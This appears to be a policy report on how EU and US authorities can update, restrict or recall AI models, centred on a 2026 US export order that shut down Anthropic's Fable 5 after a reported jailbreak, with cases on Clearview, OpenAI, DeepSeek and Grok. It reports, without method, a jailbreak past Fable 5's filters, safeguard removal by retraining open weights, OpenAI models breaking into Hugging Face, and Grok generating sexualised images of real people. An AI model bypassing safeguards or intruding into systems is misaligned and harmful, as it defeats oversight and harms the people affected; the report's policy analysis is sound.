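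In June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Schnurr wants them to exempt routine updates and give examples of changes that do and don't count as substantial. The exemption would suit companies that update often, and his paper belongs to a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. But he also suggests that the AI Office consider periodic checks on whether many small updates add up to a substantial one, which would make it harder for companies to avoid the rules by splitting up a large change.

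High-risk systems already in service stay outside the new rules until their design changes significantly, which may give the tool's maker a reason not to update it. Models on Foundry normally retire 18 months after launch, so a maker using Foundry could not avoid changes for long, and replacing the model may well count as a significant change. A tool built on a private copy of a model could stay the same, and outside the rules, for years.

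### A correction that the hospital hasn't tested

Suppose the developer releases a version that ranks chest pain more cautiously. The hospital wants to test it first, since the update may have made the model worse at ranking strokes. Until the tests are finished, the emergency room keeps using the old version, which has a known fault.

A regulator probably won't have checked the new version either. Even after December 2027, the provider of a triage tool listed in Annex III will carry out its own conformity assessment. If the tool is a medical device, an independent certification body may have to review a significant change, which makes the update safer but delays it.

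On the resale route, the hospital can choose when to switch, as long as the host keeps the old version. If the developer decides that the old version is too dangerous, it may be able to end access sooner, and the hospital could lose a tested tool before the new one is ready. A simpler short-term fix would be for the hospital to send every patient with chest pain straight to a nurse, whatever the model's ranking. It wouldn't need anyone's permission to do this.

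Developers also test new versions by sending some customers' requests to them. Schnurr notes that the law could treat this either as development, which the Act may exempt, or as use of a modified system. For high-risk systems, the Act permits real-world tests under conditions that include a test plan, registration, official oversight and the informed consent of the people involved. It has no similar procedure for general-purpose models. A hospital would want its contract to exclude its requests from such tests, because emergency room patients cannot reasonably be asked to consent to them.

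A French authority could demand changes to the triage tool, but only the Commission can enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models against the American developer. The AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. If the Office wanted the developer to strengthen the model's safeguards, it would probably begin by negotiating.

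### Open weights

A developer can't recall or correct copies of a model's weights once it has published them. If it releases a corrected version, each existing copy stays unchanged until the person running it installs the correction.

To qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption, a developer must let anyone use, modify and pass on the model free of charge. The developer may still verify users' identities before a download, as long as it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. A list of verified users would let the developer warn them about a fault, but it would miss everyone who got a copy from someone else. The licence may also prohibit uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, but this only restrains people who choose to comply or whom the developer can take to court.

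If the model carries systemic risk, the developer must keep reducing that risk after release, but it probably can't fully do this for copies it can't change. The developer can watch for new kinds of misuse, publish corrections and warn users. Its most effective precautions, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data, come before release.

Whoever runs a copy of the model controls that copy, but the Act does not always transfer the developer's duties to them. Someone who removes a model's safeguards with a little retraining will usually stay below the one-third threshold and so have none of a model provider's duties. They might still have duties as the provider or deployer of an AI system, depending on how they use the model.

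Open weights would let the hospital test one version thoroughly and keep it for as long as it liked. But someone would have to follow reports of new faults and install corrections. A small hospital running its own copy may not have staff for this, as a large cloud company might.

### DeepSeek's models on American clouds

DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that Amazon, Google and Microsoft made it available on their clouds. Customers could use the same weights under quite different conditions.

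| | DeepSeek's own app | Amazon Bedrock | Hospital's own copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | DeepSeek's, including political censorship | AWS's tools, with settings the customer can choose | The hospital's |
| Who receives the prompts | DeepSeek, in China | AWS, but not DeepSeek | The hospital |
| Who chooses the version | DeepSeek | AWS; the customer until the end date | The hospital |
| Laws on whoever runs it | Chinese law, and the laws of countries where it offers the app | US law, and the laws of countries where AWS operates | French and EU law |

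AWS let customers set their own safeguards for DeepSeek's R1 and, as with other models on its Bedrock service, did not share customers' prompts with the developer. Bedrock also isolates models from outside networks so that customers' data can't leak out. AWS shows customers how to restrict DeepSeek's models throughout their organisation. Microsoft also doesn't share prompts with the developers of models it sells directly, but it monitors use for violations of its own terms.

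Hosting DeepSeek's model in American data centres resolves worries about sending data to China, as The Stack noted, but it doesn't change what DeepSeek taught the model. DeepSeek's app filters out answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings. Those filters don't come with the weights, but DeepSeek also trained the model itself to avoid some of the same subjects. A host can add its own filters. To undo the training, it would have to retrain the model, as Perplexity did.

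DeepSeek cannot update or withdraw the copy of R1 on Amazon's machines, and a government ban on DeepSeek's own app doesn't necessarily affect that copy. AWS can still retire R1 from Bedrock on its own schedule. A hospital that had tested R1 for triage could then move the same weights to another host or to its own machines, though it would still have to test the new set-up.

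## Which country can shut a model down?

Most countries can stop people within their borders from using a model. But in June 2026 the United States sent one letter to Anthropic, and customers in every country lost access to two of the company's models. The EU can also order a foreign developer to withdraw a model, but only from the EU market, and it does not appear to have used that power yet.

### The order of 12 June

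Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model but have different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters that blocked many requests about software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

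Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic, found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past some of its filters (a "jailbreak"). The US government learned of their report. Officials tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release and turned to export controls when this failed, according to an official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, signed the letter, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. The letter immediately required Anthropic to have a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, so the order covered some of Anthropic's staff in the United States.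 Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that night and left its other models running.

After two weeks of negotiation, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June that let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an attached list (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The list included more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model. Fable 5 stayed offline for 19 days and returned worldwide on 1 July, the day after the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement for both models.

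Lutnick attached conditions. Anthropic agreed to tell the government about malicious activity, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to help write standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic also published its own, more detailed commitments to give US officials early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, tell them about significant jailbreaks, and set aside computing power for government research. No European authority has a part in these commitments.

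Anthropic had also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but stops harmless coding requests more often. So an order that only restricted access ended up changing the model's safeguards and what the developer reports, for customers in France as well as in the United States.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the government's side. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. In his letter, Lutnick expressed a more specific fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to a Reuters report published in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

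Anthropic answered in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had revealed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that no leading developer could release a new model if governments recalled models over something this narrow. The company supports letting the government block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts. It later reported that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report.

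If those tests are right, the order did not keep this attack from anyone. The tests are Anthropic's own, and the company had a great deal to lose. But the government has published no evidence against them, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. The government has a better argument about what might have come next. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people, and only safeguards separate it from Fable 5. Officials could reasonably worry that a small gap in those safeguards would lead to a larger one, though the same worry would apply to every jailbreak.

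Some commentators suspected a political motive, because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after the company refused to let it use Claude for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. However, Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. That request counts somewhat against a political motive. OpenAI agreed to it, so officials did not need to send a letter.

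### The reaction in Europe

The shutdown alarmed US allies, and Euronews' *'Wake-up call': Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access* (2026) reported on the response the next day. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. European officials renewed their calls for "AI sovereignty", and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the episode to the G7 as a warning about relying on American technology, according to the news site The State of AI.

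The order discriminated by nationality, and the first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were American. In late June, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners. European governments could complain but had no legal way to restore the service.

### What made the letter binding

US export controls mostly work through public lists of goods and technology, but the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can act more quickly by sending an "is informed" letter. BIS uses the letter to inform one company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions, without consulting the public first. It has regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

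Lutnick relied on Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations, which restricts exports based on who might receive an item or what they might do with it. The relevant section, § 744.22, lets BIS require a licence when there is "an unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence in China, Russia, Iran or one of several other listed countries. BIS reviews applications under this section with a presumption of denial.

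None of the listed countries is in the EU, yet the letter applied equally to France and Russia. The government could reply that a Russian intelligence officer can log in from outside Russia, and the section does cover some military-intelligence users wherever they are. That seems a good reason to check customers everywhere, but not a strong enough one to cut off a hospital whose identity nobody doubts. The section also defines military-intelligence use narrowly, as work such as developing, operating or repairing certain military items. Lutnick did not explain which of these uses the models would serve.

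His second ground was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the provision. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the statute's requirements for consulting other agencies and notifying the public. In the same letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether the department had tested other developers' models against the same standard.

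The order covered foreigners inside the United States because of the rule on deemed exports. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled source code to a French colleague on a work visa, this counts as an export to France even though the code stays in the United States.

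### Is answering a prompt an export?

Suppose a nurse in Lyon sends a model a patient's symptoms and gets back a ranking. Whether the developer has exported anything depends on what export rules control. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers three possibilities: the weights, the model's answers and access to the running model.

The weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But they stay on the server when the nurse uses the model, so a control on weights alone would mainly affect the developer's foreign employees, including some of the researchers the developer might need to fix a jailbreak. The hospital's model is a harder case than most because it runs in Frankfurt. If someone sent the weights there from the United States, that was an export, whoever uses the model now. A licence rule could stop the next version from going to Frankfurt,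 but it is less clear that leaving the existing copy running would count as another export.

A single answer from a model might also be an export. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers answers that would help someone carry out a cyberattack. A triage ranking would not qualify. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, points out that this theory doesn't fit Lutnick's letter well, because the letter controlled the models themselves and named no item that their answers would help anyone build.

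The letter could affect ordinary users only if it covered remote access. But in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had consistently said that remote use of cloud software is not an export as long as the customer receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website in June, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The law firm adds that Congress would have little reason to consider the Remote Access Security Act if BIS already had authority over remote access.

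The government's most promising reply concerns distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's answers. If enough prompts can reproduce much of what a model can do, access begins to resemble a transfer of the technology. The Harvard essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program (object code), yet the deemed export rule expressly excludes object code. The comparison is useful but understates the problem, since Chinese companies had already collected Claude's answers on a large scale for distillation. Even so, the risk comes from huge numbers of prompts, so it would be odd to treat one nurse's question as an export.

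The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on an exemption for published software. This seems less convincing, because the Bureau of Industry and Security exempts software that the public can get "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and Anthropic lets people use Fable 5 but doesn't let them copy it. The exemption fits open-weight models much better. Export law may therefore not cover those models at all, and even if it did, no order could recall them.

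Sanctions law may not have been a better basis. The US Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia, but the law exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

Rozenshtein found the legal framework for the order at least plausible on its face, while the Harvard essay called it a considerable stretch to treat a reply to a prompt as a release of the model's technology. The essay has the better argument on access. BIS has not clearly built on the June theory. Its November rule on remote computing controls the chips in a data centre and, according to Morrison Foerster, removed the Biden-era entry for model weights from the control list. The department would probably have to send another letter or write a new rule to restrict another model.

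### The customer who sued

Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to cancel the order. It argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export statute and that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials.

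The government lifted the order a week later, and Legion dropped the case once international access had returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the company's own lawyers at Spencer Fane. No court has therefore decided whether access to a model is an export. The government could make the same argument again, and a developer that received another letter would again have to obey an order of doubtful legality or risk criminal penalties.

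### How a nationality rule became a worldwide shutdown

Under Lutnick's letter, US citizens and permanent residents inside the United States could in principle have kept using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and the order gave it no time to build one.

Online services usually know much more about a user's location than about their citizenship. An internet address in Texas may belong to a Texan or a French student, and a payment card doesn't establish which. Citizenship is even harder to determine when people use a model through a business. When a hospital's software sends a prompt, the request carries the hospital's access key but doesn't identify the nurse who typed it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in its customer guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warned that foreign employees might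 be using the models indirectly, through internal tools or automated agents. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, called a global shutoff "the path of least resistance" for a service that handles everyone's requests on the same system.

The second letter was much easier to follow because it listed organisations and exempted their foreign staff. Anthropic could switch on the accounts of a hundred known customers without checking anyone's nationality. If the first letter had worked this way, or had given Anthropic a few weeks to check its customers, many of them might have kept their access.

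The shutdown also covered the clouds that resell Claude. When Anthropic announced the return of Fable 5 on its own services, it said it would restore access on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry "as quickly as possible", so customers of those clouds may have waited longer. Lutnick had addressed his letter only to Anthropic, but AWS runs the models on Amazon Bedrock, so AWS presumably had to carry out at least part of the shutdown. It had good reason to cooperate, because an American host that kept serving foreign customers would have taken an obvious legal risk. The order did not depend on where the servers were, so customers who had paid for a guarantee that their data would stay in the EU were not protected by that guarantee.

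Export law is a strange tool for shutting down a dangerous model. If Anthropic had been able to separate its American users from the rest, millions of Americans could have kept a product that Sacks compared to a cyber weapon. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. One of them, Ted Lieu, had also signed the letter questioning Lutnick's order. A person can consistently support giving the government this power and want Congress to define it.

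### What the EU can order

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission act against the provider of a general-purpose model, wherever the provider is based. The Commission can request that the provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider that does not comply with a request.

For AI systems, the Act defines a withdrawal as preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and a recall as getting a system back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling it. The Act does not define either term for models, though the same meanings presumably apply. The difference matters mainly for copies on customers' own machines, because if a developer stopped supplying a hosted model to the EU market, existing EU customers would presumably lose it too.

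Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. The dispute over Fable 5 ended in a similar bargain, but no published rule specified what Anthropic had to do to get its models back.

Article 93 covers only the EU market, so a recall would not oblige a Californian developer to cut off customers in Ohio or Geneva. The developer could comply without a global shutdown, because it usually knows which country a business customer is in. It might still correct the model everywhere if maintaining a separate European version cost too much.

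Under Article 79, a national authority that has good reason to think an AI system, such as the triage tool, endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority tells the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it by a deadline of no more than 15 working days. If the company doesn't act, the authority can ban or restrict the system in its own country. Other EU countries and the Commission then normally have three months to object. If none objects, the other countries must take similar measures, so a French ban can spread across the EU but not to Switzerland.

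Neither article appears to have led to a withdrawal or recall by early December 2026. The Commission has been able to use Article 93 only since 2 August, and it used a milder power to request information from OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. Article 79 will have limited use for high-risk systems until December 2027, because an authority has to find that a system breaks a rule and most of the relevant rules do not apply yet.

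| Route | Who decides | Who has to act | Where the model stops | Used by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US "is informed" letter | US Commerce Department | Developer | Wherever the letter applies; worldwide in June 2026 | Yes, for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Provider of the general-purpose model | EU | Apparently not |
| AI Act, Article 79 | National authority | Usually the provider of the AI system | That country first, then possibly the rest of the EU | Apparently not |
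| Deployer's own decision | Hospital | Hospital | The hospital's own emergency rooms | Needs no legal power |

### Stopping the hospital's model

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 11:21 pm Paris time. If it had named the model behind the hospital's triage tool, the emergency room would probably have lost the tool by Saturday morning, without warning and for a reason unrelated to its patients. The hospital would have had nobody to appeal to in France or Brussels.

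In the real case, a hospital was unlikely to rely on a three-day-old model unless its software switched to new models automatically. An order against an older model would do more harm. The hospital could move to one of the developer's other models, as Anthropic's customers could in June, but would first have to test it on its own cases. Until then, nurses would have to rank the patients themselves.

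A private copy would have given the hospital more protection. The letter required a licence to export the model, re-export it or transfer it within a country. A French hospital that already had a copy would probably not have needed a licence to keep running it. But the developer would have needed one to send a corrected version, so the hospital might have kept using a model with a known fault.

Now suppose the model has given several patients with chest pain too low a priority, and a French authority wants the tool stopped. If the tool is a medical device, the medicines and devices agency can already restrict or recall it under the EU's medical-device rules. If it isn't, Article 79 will be the natural route once the high-risk rules apply. In either case, the authority would deal with the tool's maker, or with the hospital if it built the tool, and would not need cooperation from the model's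 developer. The authority could not order the developer to withdraw the underlying model, but it could ask the Commission to use its own powers.

The Commission would have reason to consider Article 93 if hospitals in France and Spain had the same problem with different tools. Even then, recalling the whole model would be hard to justify, because every bank, school and software company in the EU that uses it would lose it over a fault that matters mostly in emergency rooms. The AI Office would more likely press the developer for a correction and leave the tools to national authorities.

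German officials could physically stop the machines in Frankfurt, but it is hard to see what legal ground they would have, because the patients and the hospital are in France. The host could also move the model to a data centre in another country.

The hospital can stop using the tool within minutes without any of these orders, and it is the only party that can do so for a purely medical reason without first persuading someone else. From December 2027, if the tool is covered as a high-risk system, Article 26 will require the hospital to suspend its use when it has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions. The hospital will also have to inform the provider or distributor and the authority. Meanwhile, the same model would keep ranking patients in Madrid until the hospital there, the maker of its tool or a regulator found out about the fault.

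## What happens when a foreign company ignores a regulator?

Often very little happens, unless the regulator can take away something the company wants. The American company Clearview AI had paid none of its roughly €100 million in European fines by April 2025. By contrast, OpenAI changed ChatGPT within a month in 2023 so that it could offer the service in Italy again. The best-documented cases concern privacy and sexual images, because regulators have had years to enforce data-protection law against AI companies and only months to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

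| Company | Main leverage | What regulators did | How the company responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI | Fines, with nothing in Europe to seize | Ordered it to delete data and pay | Ignored the EU's authorities; went to court in Britain |
| OpenAI | Access to the Italian market | Restricted ChatGPT, then fined the company | Made changes and returned in four weeks; had the fine annulled |
| DeepSeek | App stores | Italy issued a ban, South Korea sought a pause, Germany reported the app to Apple and Google | Rejected Italy's authority at first; cooperated with South Korea |
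| xAI | National blocks and the threat of investigations | Blocked Grok in three countries; opened inquiries in others | Restricted the feature worldwide |

### Clearview AI had nothing in Europe to lose

Clearview, based in New York, collects photos of faces from the public internet and sells searches of them, mainly to police forces and governments. A client uploads a picture and gets back similar faces, with links to the pages where they appeared. The company claims to have more than 60 billion photos, according to the Austrian privacy group noyb.

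In December 2021, France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, gave Clearview two months to stop processing French data and delete what it had. Clearview did neither. The CNIL fined it €20 million in October 2022 and another €5.2 million the following May, as Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* records. The second sum equals 52 days of the €100,000 daily penalty the CNIL had threatened for non-compliance. Italy and Greece each fined the company €20 million in 2022. In May 2024 the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million and issued four orders that effectively required it to stop operating in the EU, according to the Library of Congress' *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU’s General Data Protection Regulation* (2024). These fines total €95.7 million.

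Clearview had paid none of this by April 2025 and appeared to have kept the data. Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by a Greek newsroom, describes how the authorities struggled to notify the company of its fines. Greece sent its penalty notice through its consulate in New York, but nobody from Clearview collected it. Italy tried the same route and got no answer. Its state lawyers suggested hiring an American law firm. Three years after imposing its fine, Italy was still working with the US Federal Trade Commission to notify the company officially, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* (2025).

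Delivering the notice would not have been enough to collect the fine. Clearview appears to have no office, assets or representative in the EU, and no treaty obliges the United States to collect such fines. American courts enforce some foreign judgments, but the model statute that most states have adopted excludes fines and other penalties. Greek authorities couldn't register the debt for collection because Clearview has no economic activity in Europe. A Greek official told Solomon that the fine was meant to "name and shame" and that nobody expected Clearview to pay.

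Clearview says the GDPR doesn't apply to it because it has no place of business or customers in the EU. Its former chief executive also argued that it couldn't delete French residents' data because a photo doesn't reveal a person's citizenship. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell its users' citizenship either, yet it obeyed the US export order of June 2026. The difference is probably that the US government could prosecute Anthropic, while French authorities had no practical way to punish Clearview.

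European authorities have had more success with Clearview's potential customers. Sweden fined its police in 2021 for using the tool, and the Dutch authority warned Dutch organisations that they risked penalties if they used it. People in the EU can now apparently reach the service only through a VPN. Pressure on customers may have closed the European market to Clearview, but it did not remove Europeans' faces from the database, which American police can search.

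The Dutch authority has also looked into holding Clearview's directors personally liable. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. Unlike an unpaid fine, a conviction could make it risky for executives to travel to Europe.

### Britain's long argument about jurisdiction

The UK's Information Commissioner fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice. Clearview appealed, which it had not done against the EU decisions. The courts have since been considering whether the Commissioner had the power to act.

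Clearview initially won its case before the First-tier Tribunal in October 2023. 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment* explains that the tribunal accepted that the company's activities were within the territorial scope of data-protection law but held that their subject matter was not covered. Clearview's clients worked in national security and criminal law enforcement for foreign governments, and the tribunal thought this meant the law didn't cover the company's own processing either.

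In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed this. Its decision, *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), interprets UK data-protection law broadly in two ways that could matter to other AI companies. First, a company can "monitor" people's behaviour by automatically collecting and sorting their data for possible later use, even if no human is watching. Second, the law also covers a company whose processing is related to monitoring by others, such as its customers. A foreign supplier could therefore come under the law partly because of what its clients do.

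In *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the ICO welcomed the ruling as confirmation that UK data protection law covers companies that monitor UK residents, wherever they are based. But the Upper Tribunal decided only that the Commissioner had jurisdiction. It sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide whether the fine and the notice were justified.

Clearview then got permission to appeal, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. According to Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, the judges must decide whether Clearview itself monitors people, whether its processing relates to monitoring by its clients, and whether working for foreign states exempts it. Privacy International, which intervened, argues that only the states can claim that protection. The court does not appear to have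 ruled by early December.

Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that Clearview thinks an order to delete data could end its business. That would be a good reason to fight in court, but Clearview ignored the EU authorities when they also ordered deletion. More than four years after the fine, no British court has decided whether the company broke the rules.

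### OpenAI wanted to stay in Italy

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier, a bug had exposed some ChatGPT users' conversation titles and payment details to other users. OpenAI had no EU office at the time, so the Garante had as little to seize as it had with Clearview.

OpenAI nevertheless blocked ChatGPT in Italy almost at once and offered refunds to Italian subscribers. The Garante published a list of conditions, and OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, four weeks after blocking it. By then OpenAI had expanded its privacy information, given Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training, and started asking Italian users to confirm their age. It had also let users everywhere turn off their chat history, though it may have been planning to do that anyway.

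OpenAI was probably trying to keep the whole European market, since Italy alone brought in too little to justify the effort. The company later said that a fine of €15 million was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue for the period in question, which implies revenue of less than €1 million. Authorities in other EU countries had begun asking the same questions as Italy, and they set up a joint task force on ChatGPT that April.

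The Garante continued its investigation after ChatGPT returned. In November 2024 it imposed the €15 million fine and ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media, according to Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces 15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025). According to the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Garante alleged that OpenAI had failed to notify it of the March 2023 data breach, had not shown a legal basis for training its models on personal data, had an inadequate privacy policy and did not verify users' ages. It also alleged that OpenAI had not carried out an information campaign that the Garante had ordered in 2023.

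OpenAI challenged the decision in court in Rome. The court suspended it in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The annulment cancelled both the fine and the new information campaign, according to a notice by OpenAI's lawyers, WSGR's *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026).

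The court annulled the fine almost entirely on a procedural point, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's EUR15M fine and it wasn't even close*. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. A company with no EU establishment has no lead authority, so each country can act for itself, as Italy did in 2023. OpenAI then set up an Irish subsidiary in early 2024. Rijo's *Italian court annuls €15M OpenAI GDPR fine on jurisdictional grounds* summarises the ruling as finding that the Garante no longer had jurisdiction when it issued its fine that November. The judgment therefore settles little about whether OpenAI had broken the law.

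PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* criticizes this system for giving companies a reason to choose where they set up. That seems right, although OpenAI had ordinary business reasons to open an office in Dublin, and the system spares companies from conflicting orders across the EU. A local office gives regulators something to fine, but it can also take a case away from the regulator that has done most of the work. The Garante achieved far more with its quick restriction in 2023, which carried no fine, than with the penalty it took another year and a half to prepare.

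### DeepSeek and the app stores

DeepSeek's chatbot became one of the world's most downloaded apps in January 2025, when the company had no office in the EU. On 28 January the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored the data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante called the answer completely insufficient, and on 30 January it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data.

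By then, the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. That made it harder for new users to get, but people who had downloaded it could reportedly keep using it, and the website stayed reachable. An app store controls installation, so removing a chatbot from it doesn't block access through a browser.

DeepSeek was more cooperative with Italy's competition authority, which opened a case in June 2025 over whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its chatbot can invent information. The authority closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve its warnings. DeepSeek may have cooperated more in this case because adding a warning costs much less than changing where a company keeps its data.

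South Korea's privacy regulator had more success. DeepSeek appointed a local representative in February 2025 and admitted that it had not fully considered Korean privacy law. At the regulator's suggestion, it suspended new downloads of its app on 15 February, though existing users could still open the app and anyone could use the website. In April the regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without proper consent. This included sending users' prompts to an affiliate of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which DeepSeek had stopped doing by then. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, and downloads resumed on 28 April.

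Berlin's data-protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek in May 2025 to stop unlawfully transferring data to China or withdraw its app. When it did neither, she reported the app to Apple and Google in June as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. Her report was a request to block the app rather than a ban, because the Act required the two companies to assess the report but left the decision to them. The app seems to have stayed in their German stores for at least some months.

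None of these measures affected the copies of DeepSeek's models that other companies run.

### Grok's sexualised images

Around the start of 2026, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photos. Grok, made by Musk's company xAI, produced sexualised images of real women and in some cases of children, and posted many of them publicly.

X first limited the feature to paying subscribers on 9 January. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, Malaysia followed on 11 January and the Philippines later that week. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced one on 14 January. Later that day X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for all users. It also said it would block users from generating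 such images in places where they are illegal.

The three Asian countries lifted their blocks between 21 January and 1 February after the company promised further safeguards. While the blocks lasted, users could bypass them with a VPN, and Grok's account on X reportedly kept replying to people in Malaysia.

Even a perfect national block would have done little for the people in the pictures. A user in Texas could still digitally undress a woman from Jakarta, and the image could reach people she knew. Only changing the feature for users everywhere could prevent that. By contrast, switching off the hospital's triage tool in France would protect every patient in the French emergency room.

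The worldwide change had its own weakness, since the company decided what to restrict and judged whether the restriction worked. Journalists at *The Guardian* and Reuters could still get sexualised images of real people from Grok in the weeks after the announcement. X also applied only part of its new policy worldwide, and the rest depended on local law.

No one can say which country caused the change. Indonesia's block came first, but Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, and X may have worried more about that or about advertisers. The formal investigations had reached no conclusion by mid-January, so the threat of a decision and the bad publicity seem to have been enough for a partial fix.

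The EU has since banned AI systems that make such images without consent. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that fines can reach €35 million and that, when the ban took effect on 2 December, the Commission was already questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how these apps reach users through their platforms. A small app maker abroad may be as hard to find as Clearview's representative in New York, but the companies that carry its app or advertising have offices in Dublin.

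### What the AI Office can do

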